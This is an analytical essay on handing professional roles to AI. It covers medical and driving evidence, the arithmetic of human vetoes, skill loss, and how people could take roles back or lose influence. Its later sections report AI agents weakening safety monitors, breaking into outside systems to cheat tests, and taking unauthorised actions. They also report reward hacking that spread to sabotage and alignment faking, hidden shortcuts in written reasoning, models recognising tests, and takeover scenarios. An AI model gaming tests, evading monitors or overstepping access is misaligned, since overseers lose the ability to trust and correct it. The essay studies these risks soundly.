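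No patient's health depended on these answers, so the simulation "did not establish patient outcomes", according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Every patient in the journal's cases also had a disease notable enough to publish, so the test could not penalise the AI for alarming healthy people. A separate study from Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, also published in *Science*, was closer to real practice. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model assessed actual emergency cases at three points between triage and admission, and matched or often beat the doctors. But the hospital had already treated those patients, so no one acted on the AI's recommendations. Microsoft now plans a study at the same hospital to compare its system's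 advice with the doctors', according to Begeek's *DxO* (2026).

On this evidence, a generalist with a baffling patient should want the AI's opinion and would be taking a risk by ignoring it. But the evidence doesn't show what would happen to her patients if she left, because she also decides whom to believe, notices that a man's wife answers all his questions for him, and rings on Friday to ask whether the tablets are working.

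### Easy questions, every time

*Humanity's First Exam*, by Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026), tests AI on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants, and 18 models answered each question six times. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but the researchers estimated that they would get all four variants in a family right four times each only 85.8% of the time on average.

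People in a role face the same sort of question repeatedly, so those who depend on them have more reason to care about the lower figure, which requires every answer to be right. It also shows larger differences between models that otherwise score similarly. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on single tries and by 29.4 points when every answer had to be right.

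These figures overstate how often AI slips in everyday use, because the researchers kept only questions that some model had already got wrong. People answered 90.8% correctly on one try, below the best models, and nobody tested them for consistency. If mistakes fell at random, a person with that score would get sixteen out of sixteen only about 21% of the time. Human mistakes surely don't fall at random, so the true figure is probably higher, but it would be rash to assume that a person would beat 86%.

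The models' errors cluster on particular questions. If they fell at random, the top five models would have managed sixteen out of sixteen only about 60% of the time, and they did much better than that. This clustering helps a hospital that can find out which questions the models get wrong, but it makes asking again a less effective way to remove errors. Checking with a second company's model may not help either, since in one family of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant and mostly got the other three right.

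Some of the failures are relevant to unfamiliar cases. Kelly and colleagues found that in 8% of the wrong answers, the model had solved the well-known version of a puzzle, or accepted a false premise, and missed the detail that someone had changed. A patient whose illness matches the textbook in all but one respect presents a similar problem. Most of the errors were more basic, though: 73% came from misperceiving an image, and giving a model more time to reason helped far less with those than with text.

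### Research

The laboratory head from the beginning can learn more from OpenAI, which publishes estimates of how its own researchers use AI agents, systems that carry out a series of steps on their own. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, estimates that in October agents completed 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, with no human help, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Success also varied widely by type of task. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives estimated success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

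Some of the rise may come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate, as the company acknowledged. It published no comparable success rate for people, so the figures show how often an agent can work alone, but not whether it works better than a colleague. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, which covers the company's previous report, notes that people had stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, and that high-level planning made up little of the agents' work.

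Planning is most of what the laboratory head does. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that researchers interviewed by OpenAI complained about the agents' judgement. They credited people with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that the company's coding agent had helped to produce key insights for a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas. So the head has reason to think that she still does the central part of her role better than the AI, but no reason to think that this will be true in two years.

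A success rate is also a poor guide to how bad a failure can be. EconoTimes reports that in October OpenAI disclosed that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag bad behaviour by AI. In a table of completed tasks, this would count as one failure at most. Mistakes in research also spread. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI released a set of mathematical results from an internal model on 6 October and withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day, because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it. A laboratory head spends much of her time trying to keep several projects from building on one wrong result, and nobody has measured how well an agent would do that.

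### Driving

Driverless cars, the example that supporters of handover gave in the Axios report, are also their best case, because crashes are easy to count and cars travel many miles. In *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), researchers at the driverless taxi company Waymo, examined 56.7 million miles driven with nobody at the wheel, up to the end of January 2025. They took the crashes from reports that Waymo must file with the American road safety regulator, and compared them with human crash rates for the same kinds of vehicle and road in the same cities.

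Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than the human benchmark, and 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions. They had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse. The cars did not do significantly worse than people in any of the eleven types of crash examined.

Waymo's own staff did the analysis, but with a difference this large, small flaws in the method are unlikely to reverse the result. The record is too short, however, to show whether the cars prevent deaths. Americans suffer a little over one road death per 100 million miles, so the expected number for human drivers over the distance Waymo covered is less than one. The benchmark also includes people who were drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. A careful fifty-year-old who never drinks is safer than average, and she cannot tell from Waymo's figures whether a driverless car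 would be safer than she is, or by how much. All the data come from cities that Waymo chose and mapped in advance, so they are weak evidence about driving on a mountain road in snow.

Even so, a city could reasonably rely on these results for taxis. Passengers and pedestrians mainly need a taxi driver to keep them safe, and the study measured injuries directly. A driver's other duties, such as helping an old man to his door, matter, but they are small enough for a city to arrange separately. The comparison is much weaker for a judge or a head of department, whose failures nobody can count the way the study counted injuries.

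### Whether to keep a veto

Suppose the evidence does favour the AI. A cautious hospital might let the AI decide and give the surgeon a veto, on the theory that two checks are safer than one. Whether they are depends on how good she is at telling its mistakes from its successes. Let a be the share of decisions the AI gets right, c the share of its errors that she corrects, and f the share of its right answers that she spoils by overruling them. With her veto, the share of right decisions is:

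a(1 − f) + (1 − a)c

A surgeon's veto can do harm even if she corrects many of the AI's errors and rarely spoils its right answers. In a hypothetical example, the AI is right 95% of the time, and the surgeon corrects 40% of its errors and spoils 5% of its right answers. In 10,000 decisions, the AI makes 500 errors, and she corrects 200 of them, but she also spoils 475 of its 9,500 right answers. Her veto lowers accuracy from 95% to 92.25%.

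The veto improves accuracy only if c divided by f is greater than a divided by 1 − a. If the AI is right 95% of the time, she must be more than 19 times as likely to overrule it when it is wrong as when it is right. If it is right 99% of the time, she must be more than 99 times as likely. The condition is easy to meet when the AI is weak. OpenAI's agents finished 35% of the longer research tasks by themselves, and at that level a supervisor helps as long as she is a little more than half as likely to rescue a failure as to ruin a success. The same laboratory head could therefore be right to supervise closely this year and wrong to do so a few years later because the AI has improved, even if she is still as good at her job.

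The calculation so far treats every error as equally bad. Suppose instead that each error the surgeon catches would have done ten times as much harm as any other. Without the veto, the 2% of decisions she would have corrected do ten units of harm each and the other 3% that are wrong do one, so the expected harm is 0.23 units per decision. With the veto, the wrong decisions are the 3% she misses and the 4.75% she spoils, and the expected harm falls to 0.0775, even though she still makes more mistakes than she prevents. The veto reduces expected harm whenever the errors she catches are more than about 2.4 times as harmful as the rest.

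This assumption is plausible, because the AI that misreads unusual bile ducts makes the kind of gross error that a person in the room would notice. But the result also assumes that her own mistakes do little harm. If overruling a right answer also adds ten units of loss, the loss with the veto rises to 0.505, more than double the loss without it. Her veto is therefore safest where wrongly overruling the AI does little harm. If she can postpone a routine operation, a mistaken veto means that someone waits a fortnight, but in an emergency it may mean that someone dies.

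The hospital can also limit the veto to decisions in which people have an advantage. Kelly and colleagues found that people were worst at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, while counting objects and reading text in images were easy for people and hard for models. The people and the models answered partly different sets of questions, so only the order of difficulty can be compared, not the scores. Still, this suggests that a nurse who counts the swabs before the surgeon closes the wound should be able to stop the AI, while someone who disagrees with its calculation of a dose should probably ask another person to check the calculation before overruling it.

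This arithmetic doesn't settle the matter if the AI's errors aren't honest mistakes. An AI that did not care about the patients might go wrong where she was least likely to look, and then a c measured on ordinary mistakes would be far too high.

### People and AI together

Many experiments bear on c and f, though few report them in that form. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with an AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. An AI company that reports only the first comparison can make its product look like a useful partner even when its customers would get better results from either the person or the AI working alone.

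Adding AI tended to help when people were better than the AI at the task, and adding people tended to hurt when the AI was better. In one experiment, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and the two together with 69%. In another, people identified birds in pictures with 81% accuracy and the AI with 73%, but together they reached 90%, evidently because the people knew when to ignore the AI. The pooled results were also worse for decisions than for creating things such as text and images, which is a reason for caution in designing a veto, since a veto is a decision.

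Those experiments used older systems, many of them narrow programs that sorted images or predicted a number. Later studies with language models have had more mixed results. Goh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave written cases to 50 doctors and let half of them use GPT-4. The doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, barely above the 74% for those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. In a 2025 trial from the same group, 92 doctors answered questions about how to treat patients. Those who used GPT-4 did clearly better than those who did not, and about as well as GPT-4 alone. Together, the two trials give little evidence that a doctor who reviews the AI's work will improve it. They also used a model that is now several generations old, and people need better grounds to overrule a stronger one.

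A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening in about 106,000 women had a better result (Hernström et al., 2025). In the usual arrangement, two radiologists read every scan. In the other, an AI scored each scan for risk, and two radiologists read those with the highest scores while one read the rest, with the AI's marks to guide them. The second arrangement found 6.4 cancers per thousand women, compared with 5.0 in the first, and cut readings by 44%. It may have worked better because the radiologists still made the decisions and used the AI to see where to look most carefully, rather than being asked simply to approve or reject its decisions.

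The trial had no group in which the AI read the scans alone, so it cannot show whether the radiologists made the AI's results better or worse. A hospital considering replacing people needs that third group, and it needs to repeat the comparison whenever the AI or the people change. Surgeons who still operate every week will provide the first measurement of c, but if they stop operating, they may not catch the same errors ten years later.

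## Whether the role can be taken back

Suppose a hospital hands its gallbladder operations to an AI. Ten years later, its board will want people to do them again only if someone has noticed that the AI is failing. The hospital will then need surgeons who can still operate, records of what the AI has been doing, and the legal power to put surgeons back in charge. It can lose any of these without anyone deciding to give it up, even if the contract promised that the hospital could take the operations back.

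### Whether people keep the skill

The best-known evidence that skills fade comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, looking for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Patients whose doctors find adenomas more often are less likely to die of bowel cancer. AI systems can now mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, studied how doctors' unaided performance changed after they started using such a system.

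A retrospective study compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced endoscopists in four Polish centres did without AI in the three months before an AI system was introduced and the three months after. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%), a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If working with AI caused the whole fall, then in about one unaided examination in seventeen the doctors missed an adenoma they would previously have found.

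But doctors were not randomly assigned to work with or without AI, so something else may have changed between the two periods, and the review mentions trends over time, the season and the mix of patients. The mix matters a great deal, because the odds of finding an adenoma were 3.6 times as high in patients aged 60 or over as in younger ones, according to HMP Global Learning Network, a medical news publisher. The odds were 31% lower after exposure to AI. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they could not adjust for unrecorded differences, and three months is too short to distinguish a lasting loss from a temporary one. The review found no other direct evidence that clinicians lose skill this way.

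A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used AI. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after. The seven less experienced doctors did so in 31.9% before, 39.5% with AI and 36.3% after. The difference between their before and after rates was not statistically significant after adjustment.

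Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had given it up, so the effect may fade once the AI is gone. That would make it easier to take the role back. But the experienced Norwegians may have shown no clear loss because they never relied on the AI, which did not improve their results even while they had it. The trial was also too small to rule out a real loss. Its margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one.

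All of these doctors kept doing colonoscopies, so neither study shows what happens to a surgeon who has not operated for ten years. Evidence from airline pilots may help, since they can go a long time without flying by hand for more than a few minutes. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft fairly well. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out what to do next and recognising a failed instrument. If surgery is similar, a returning surgeon may regain her manual skills sooner than her judgement about when to stop.

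### Where the next experts come from

Refresher courses can help people who once had a skill, but if a profession stops taking beginners, eventually nobody will be left to take the courses. Suppose a department of thirty surgeons hires one each year, and one retires each year after a thirty-year career. If it stops hiring, then ten years later it has twenty surgeons, each with at least ten years of experience. Their average experience has risen from about fifteen years to twenty, so the department looks stronger. If it starts hiring again and a recruit needs fifteen years to become an expert, only five of those twenty will still be working when the first recruit is ready.

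Departments can drift into this because the routine work beginners do usually covers the cost of training them. A junior programmer fixes small bugs while she learns how the whole system fits together. If an AI fixes the bugs for a few dollars, her employer has to pay for her training outright and may then lose her to a competitor, so each firm would rather hire experts trained by another firm.

There are signs that this has begun. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from the American payroll company ADP that cover millions of workers. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 11%. In the other three-fifths it rose by about 10%. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if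 it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). A year earlier the gap was 15%. The researchers found no comparable gap among experienced workers and no widespread job loss.

The gap came mainly from firms hiring fewer young people rather than from more of them leaving, and it was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to replace tasks. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI may be taking over the "checkable, process-intensive tasks that historically justified entry-level headcount", while senior staff keep an advantage in knowledge that comes only from experience. A profession that kept its senior staff but hired fewer young people would look healthy for a decade.

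The paper does not claim that AI caused the divergence between exposed and other occupations. Some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and the gap is smaller after accounting for education and larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. But it kept widening long after interest rates peaked, which counts against the popular rival explanation that higher rates caused it.

There is less reason to blame AI in Canada. CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026) describes a Statistics Canada study that found "no broad evidence" of a substantial effect on hiring. Between mid-2022 and mid-2026, the hiring rate for workers aged 15 to 29 fell from 4% to 3.3% in jobs with little exposure to AI, but only from 3.2% to 3% in jobs where AI could most easily replace people. The rate in coding jobs dropped further, from 2.5% to 1.9%, but it had been above 5% around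 2020 and 2021, so firms may have hired too many people during the pandemic. The Bank of Canada found that unemployed people have had more difficulty getting work in highly exposed occupations, but that this began in 2019, before generative AI could have caused it.

*Generative AI*, a post by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues published by the Banque de France in October 2026, reports that permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more since late 2022 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the drop at 75,000 permanent contracts a year among people aged 21 to 29. But fewer contracts are also ending, and firms that use AI intensively employ about as many people as other firms. That is reassuring about unemployment, but less so about taking the role back, since a firm can keep the same number of staff for years while hiring fewer beginners.

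None of these studies can show how much of the decline is due to AI, and that matters for predicting whether the decline will continue. But a medical college or engineering institute whose intake of trainees has halved will be short of experts in fifteen years, whatever the cause.

Beginners who are hired must also learn the work, which is harder if an AI does it for them. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin asked 52 programmers, most of them junior, to learn an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a test afterwards, compared with 67% for those without one. Programmers who asked the assistant for explanations did better than those who had it write the code. AI can also help people learn. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (2025), Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues found that doctors who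 learned colonoscopy with AI did better in their later examinations than conventionally trained doctors, although the study included only six doctors.

### Records and the legal power to return

A surgeon who takes over again from an AI has to find out what happened while she was away. If the AI has changed the operation every few months and kept notes that only another program can use, she will operate on patients whose anatomy isn't described in any textbook.

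Even notes written for people leave things out. In the 2000s the United States needed more of a secret material for nuclear warheads, code-named Fogbank, which it had last made in the 1980s. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, reported in 2009 that few records of the process had survived and almost all the staff who understood it had retired or left. Making it again cost an extra $69 million and delayed the warheads by at least a year. Engineers discovered that the original process had depended on an impurity in one of the ingredients. The original makers hadn't known this, so they couldn't have recorded it. An AI might also not know which of its habits matter.

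A hospital can test its records each year by having a team that has not worked with the AI use them to run the service for a week. The first test would probably go badly, which is a good reason to hold it while the previous staff can still answer questions.

The legal power to resume a role can also disappear without anyone repealing it. The company that supplies the AI may own the software and the data. Surgeons who have not operated enough recently may lose their permission to operate. Courts tend to judge doctors by accepted practice, so once that means AI surgery, a surgeon who operates herself may have to explain why she took the risk, and her insurer may refuse to cover her. The board could then still have the right to end the contract even though every surgeon it called on would be breaking a rule. Across a whole society, people might also lack the political and economic leverage to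 insist on their rights.

A better contract would end the handover every few years unless the board votes to renew it. Under an ordinary contract, the AI keeps the role until the board acts to remove it, which busy members may not do when nothing seems wrong.

### Noticing that something is wrong

The hospital can compare the AI's results with those of its surgeons while both are operating. Once every patient goes to the AI, the hospital can compare the AI's results only with the AI's earlier results.

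Suppose an update doubles the AI's death rate from 1% to 2%. In a year of two hundred operations, the hospital should expect four deaths instead of two. If the board raises the alarm whenever it sees four or more deaths in a year, it has only a 57% chance of catching the worse AI that year, and a 14% chance of raising a false alarm if the AI has not worsened. Fifty hospitals that pooled their counts would easily detect the change, because they would see about two hundred deaths where they expected one hundred.

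The laboratory head does not have fifty laboratories whose results can be pooled. If an AI in her job gradually stops funding slow, strange projects, no one can count the discoveries that are never made as a result. The board will read an annual report full of real successes, quite possibly written by the AI. Someone who had spent years in the field might sense that the laboratory was taking fewer risks, but after a long handover there may be few such people left. The board could ask outside scientists to choose a tenth of the projects and compare the results with those of the AI's choices, which would also give the scientists some practice.

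### What recall is worth

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on noticing. Count the value of the surgeons' work as zero, so that anything better is positive. The AI has a 90% chance of being good, in which case it adds 10 a year, and a 10% chance of having a serious fault, in which case it costs 50 a year. If the hospital hands over the role irreversibly, the expected value over ten years is:

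10 × (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50) = 40

Now suppose the hospital spends 1 a year to keep its surgeons trained, and takes the role back after one year if the AI is faulty. A good AI is then worth 9 a year for ten years. A faulty one costs 51 in the first year and nothing afterwards, because the surgeons are back at work:

0.9 × 90 − 0.1 × 51 = 75.9

The ability to take the role back has nearly doubled the value of the handover. But if the fault stays hidden for all ten years, the hospital loses 51 in each of them:

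0.9 × 90 − 0.1 × 510 = 30

Being able to take the role back is only as valuable as the hospital's ability to detect the AI's failure. If the hospital never notices a failure, keeping surgeons trained is worse than the irreversible handover, because the hospital has paid to train surgeons it never called on. Each extra year before anyone notices lowers the expected value by 5.1, so after about eight years the training is no longer worth its cost.

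False alarms also reduce the value of being able to take the role back. Suppose the board makes one final decision at the end of the first year, using a test as poor as the count of deaths in a single hospital. The board then removes a faulty AI 57% of the time and a good one 14% of the time. Under these assumptions the handover is worth about 46, only slightly more than the irreversible one. A hospital in this position might gain more by joining a national register of results than by spending the same money on training.

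### Skills nobody needs back

The hospital's finance director could object that nine times out of ten these surgeons train for a job they will never do. On the example's numbers, and assuming the board spots a fault within a year, paying them makes sense only if the chance of a serious fault is above about 2%. The chance may be lower than that for an AI that has worked well in hundreds of hospitals for a decade. If so, the board could reasonably stop paying them, provided the AI's good record comes from tests that would have revealed a fault.

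Societies have safely let thousands of skills go. Hardly anyone can operate a manual lift, calculate with logarithm tables or make a flint axe, and it would be silly to pay people to stay in practice. These skills were safe to lose because a stuck lift is obvious at once, there are plenty of other ways to cut wood, and anyone can learn to use logarithm tables in an afternoon. Losing surgical skill would be riskier because surgery takes fifteen years to learn and its mistakes can stay hidden, since a patient with a badly joined bile duct may feel well for months.

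People sometimes misjudge which skills they can do without. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching officers to navigate by the stars when satellite navigation made it seem pointless, then brought the subject back in 2015, partly because an enemy might disable the satellites. The Academy could do this easily because books still described the method and some people still knew it.

Surgeons have to operate on patients to stay in practice, which puts those patients at a risk that the finance director's budget leaves out. At the earlier death rates of 3% for the surgeon and 1% for the AI, fifty practice operations a year lead to one extra death on average. A patient could reasonably refuse to be one of the fifty, even though the practice might protect many others later. The hospital can reduce the risk by using simulators and by giving surgeons the operations they do about as well as the AI. A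 region that once employed four hundred surgeons might also need to keep only a few dozen, as long as some of them are young and all of them teach.

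## How human interests can stop counting

If a region keeps a few dozen surgeons in practice, they can take over again from an AI that operates badly. But the region may never see a reason to replace an AI that operates very well and is indifferent to its patients. The death rate would stay low as long as the AI was pursuing a low death rate, and nobody would find out how it would treat patients if it had more to gain from something else.

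People's interests can also stop counting when every AI faithfully does what its owner asks. Hospitals, companies and governments look after people partly because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. Each role handed to AI makes them need people a little less.

### Skill without concern

A surgeon's knowledge of anatomy would be just as useful to a torturer. Patients seldom worry about this, because human surgeons also have reasons not to harm them. Most feel for a frightened patient, all can go to prison for harming one, and any may need an operation one day. Medical schools largely take these reasons for granted and focus on teaching subjects like anatomy.

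An AI learns much of its skill in training, when a program scores its attempts and adjusts it towards whatever scored well. If the score depends on the death rate, training favours anything that lowers the death rate, including turning away the sickest patients. People respond to the same incentive. The economist David Dranove and his colleagues found that hospitals in New York and Pennsylvania shifted towards healthier patients after the states began publishing death rates for heart bypass operations in the early 1990s. But surgeons knew what being turned away meant for a dying patient, and some presumably refused to do it, whereas an indifferent AI would take the patient only if that improved its score.

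Reward hacking is when a model earns a high score by a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes an extreme case from July 2026, in which hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face to find out how to get away with cheating on a test.

Anthropic's models also got into real computer systems without permission that summer. In three incidents, they reached the internet through a mistake in an outside company's test environment. In a fourth, the UK AI Security Institute had given Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a security test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to lax security and two faults in the models, including a "willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task". Concern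 for the systems' owners did not stop the models once the testers had switched off the usual safeguards against hacking. Because those safeguards were off, the incidents are a poor guide to how often customers would see such behaviour.

A capable AI might still come to care about people. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), the philosopher Adam Bales lists several ways this could happen. Developers may control an AI's goals well enough to ensure that it has at least some respect for people. Training may leave it with firm rules against harming anyone. An AI clever enough to take power may also be clever enough to see why people matter. Companies might refuse to release an AI that didn't care about people. Language models may also make it easier to give an AI decent goals.

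Recent progress has most strengthened the point about language models. A developer can now tell a model to treat patients decently and expect it to understand roughly what a nurse would understand, whereas older systems needed a numerical score for everything. But a model can understand people's interests without caring about them, which is also a problem for the hope that intelligence brings concern. A confidence trickster, for example, usually understands his victim's feelings very well. Companies could refuse to release an indifferent AI only if they noticed that it was indifferent.

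### What good behaviour under test can show

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and reading it is one of the best ways to catch a shortcut, but this method can easily stop working. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any product, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, so a supervisor reading the reasoning would have thought the problem was going away. Meanwhile, signs of shortcuts in the model's actual solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

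If those signs are a fair measure of the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number left unmentioned rose from about 11 to about 46. In a comparable run where the penalty did not reach the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to leave more of them unmentioned. This could happen without the model planning to deceive anyone, since training discouraged certain words and the model used fewer of them.

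Google gives this as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning (Dragan and Popa, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, 2026). A hospital could make the same mistake without training a model itself. If it cancels contracts whenever an AI's explanations sound worrying, suppliers will have a reason to produce AI whose explanations sound fine.

Models also differ in how well they can control what they write while reasoning, and developers may not know how well their own models can do this. In *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, Cheng (2026) points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at it. When the model came out, nobody knew this, because the test that measures it didn't exist yet.

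Good behaviour in conversation may not carry over to work, so a hospital that chose its AI by interview could miss serious misbehaviour. Hubinger (2025) and colleagues at Anthropic and the research group Redwood Research taught a model about reward hacking, then trained it on real Anthropic programming tasks where it could cheat. It learned to cheat, as they expected. It also began to cooperate with malicious users, pretend to share its trainers' aims and attempt sabotage, including in the code for the researchers' own paper. Standard safety training with chat-like prompts made it behave well in chat-like tests, but it went on misbehaving when it worked as an agent.

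The same researchers found remedies. In one, they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. It still cheated, but the cheating no longer led to sabotage and the other bad behavior. Training can reduce faults like these once someone has found them.

A model may also behave well because it has recognised a test. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) looked for this in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, using a method that translates a model's internal activity into English. One copy of the model turns the activity, which is a long list of numbers, into a description. Another copy tries to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone, and training rewards the pair when the result is close to the original. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the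 model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. The training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true, but the researchers confirmed their findings with other methods.

How much a clean record proves therefore depends on how often an AI indifferent to people would fail the tests, which the record doesn't show. Suppose a hospital puts the chance that its AI is indifferent to patients at 10%, and runs 300 tests in which the AI could gain by harming one. The AI passes them all, as one that cared about patients certainly would. If an indifferent AI would fail one such test in a hundred, the chance that this one is indifferent drops to about 0.5%. But if an indifferent AI would recognise nearly every test and fail only one in ten thousand, the chance drops only to about 9.7%.

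Looking inside the model could settle the matter if interpretability tools were good enough. On 3 December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it had shifted from trying to explain neural networks completely to safety work with nearer-term results. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the company already runs monitors based on translating internal activity into text, but that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Reliable tools are increasingly needed because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Smith, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, describes a similar change at Google DeepMind in 2025.

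There is also evidence that current models behave well. Dragan and Popa report that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it, although in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. Goodfire found a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking and built detectors for it that can run while a model works. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic judges it "very unlikely" that its models have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company has failed to notice.

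Anthropic supports that judgement with its experience of earlier models, experiments with adversarially designed training, an analysis of how it trained the current models, and its tests of them. It treats none of these as enough by itself, and considers such misalignment only "somewhat unlikely" on the basis of two of them. Combining them supports a stronger conclusion only to the extent that they are independent. Anthropic lists among the limitations the possibility that models recognise tests more often than it believes, which would weaken both its tests of the current models and its confidence in the earlier ones.

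On balance, the faults found so far look more like too much eagerness to complete a task than a hidden plan. That is a reasonable basis for giving an AI a role only if people can take it back, because the company's judgement is about models whose work people still supervise.

### From indifference to disempowerment

An indifferent AI might leave people alone, much as most people don't care about moss but rarely go out of their way to destroy it. Bales asks what else would have to be true for a powerful AI to disempower humanity. He separates power to do things from power over others. A researcher who cures cancer gains money and can do more with her life, but her gain doesn't make her patients poorer, and they can do more with their lives too. The usual argument that AI will seek power concerns the power to do things, since money, computers and energy help with almost any goal. It doesn't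 follow that people would lose power.

Bales distinguishes several ways people could lose power. Domination means AI holds illegitimate power over them. Incapacitation means they can no longer build good lives, for example because they cannot get food, shelter or company. Disenfranchisement means humanity loses its influence over where civilisation goes. One can happen without another. If people kept the Earth while AI settled the rest of the galaxy, they might live very well and still have no say in most of what happened.

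An AI would have a reason to control people only if it needed their labour or expected them to interfere. A weak AI couldn't control them, and a sufficiently strong one might not need to. The danger of domination is therefore greatest between these extremes, in what Bales calls the Goldilocks zone, though he thinks this zone may not exist. Even an AI within it might prefer trade to force, because people could retaliate with the help of the AI systems they still controlled.

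An AI seeking resources could harm people without controlling them. It might take the land and energy they depend on, even if they were neither useful nor a threat to it. Bales thinks the risk depends on the scope of the AI's goals. A trading program asked whether to sell a particular share within the next minute needs few resources, but one that aims to make as much money as possible, for ever, could always use more.

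Bales concludes that the case for radical disempowerment is fairly strong if AI becomes vastly more capable than people and pursues goals without limit, but that the arguments for expecting such AI are speculative. His distinction between narrow and unlimited goals is useful, but the incidents of 2026 show that a model with a narrow goal can still harm outsiders, for example by breaking into a stranger's computer while working on its task.

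Handing over roles also weakens some of the reassurance in his paper. One of his conditions for AI gaining power is that people voluntarily hand over a great deal of it, and they partly meet that condition each time they place a ministry or power grid under AI control. The threat of retaliation also becomes weaker once people have forgotten how to run the grid themselves.

Bales mentions but sets aside the possibility that many AI systems with modest goals could together produce a result that none of them was aiming for, as locusts strip a field though each eats very little.

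### When every AI does as it is told

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could permanently lose their influence in this way, without any AI rebelling or seizing anything. In their account, institutions serve people partly because people make them, by voting, striking or shopping elsewhere, and partly because institutions have never been able to run without people. During the Boer War, for example, the British army rejected so many volunteers as unfit that the alarm helped to bring about free school meals in 1906. Even members of Parliament who didn't care about poor children had a reason to feed them, because the army would need healthy recruits.

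Kulveit and colleagues suspect that institutions' need for people does more than voting or boycotts to keep those institutions serving human interests. This need is easy to overlook because every known society has had it.

In the economy, companies need people's work, and people spend their wages on what companies make. For over a century, about 60% of American output has gone to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the total. Someone can buy a coffee because thousands of people worked to supply it and because her own work earns the wages to pay for it. If AI does the work, those wages stop. Companies will then make what the remaining buyers want, and more and more of those buyers may be other companies run by AI.

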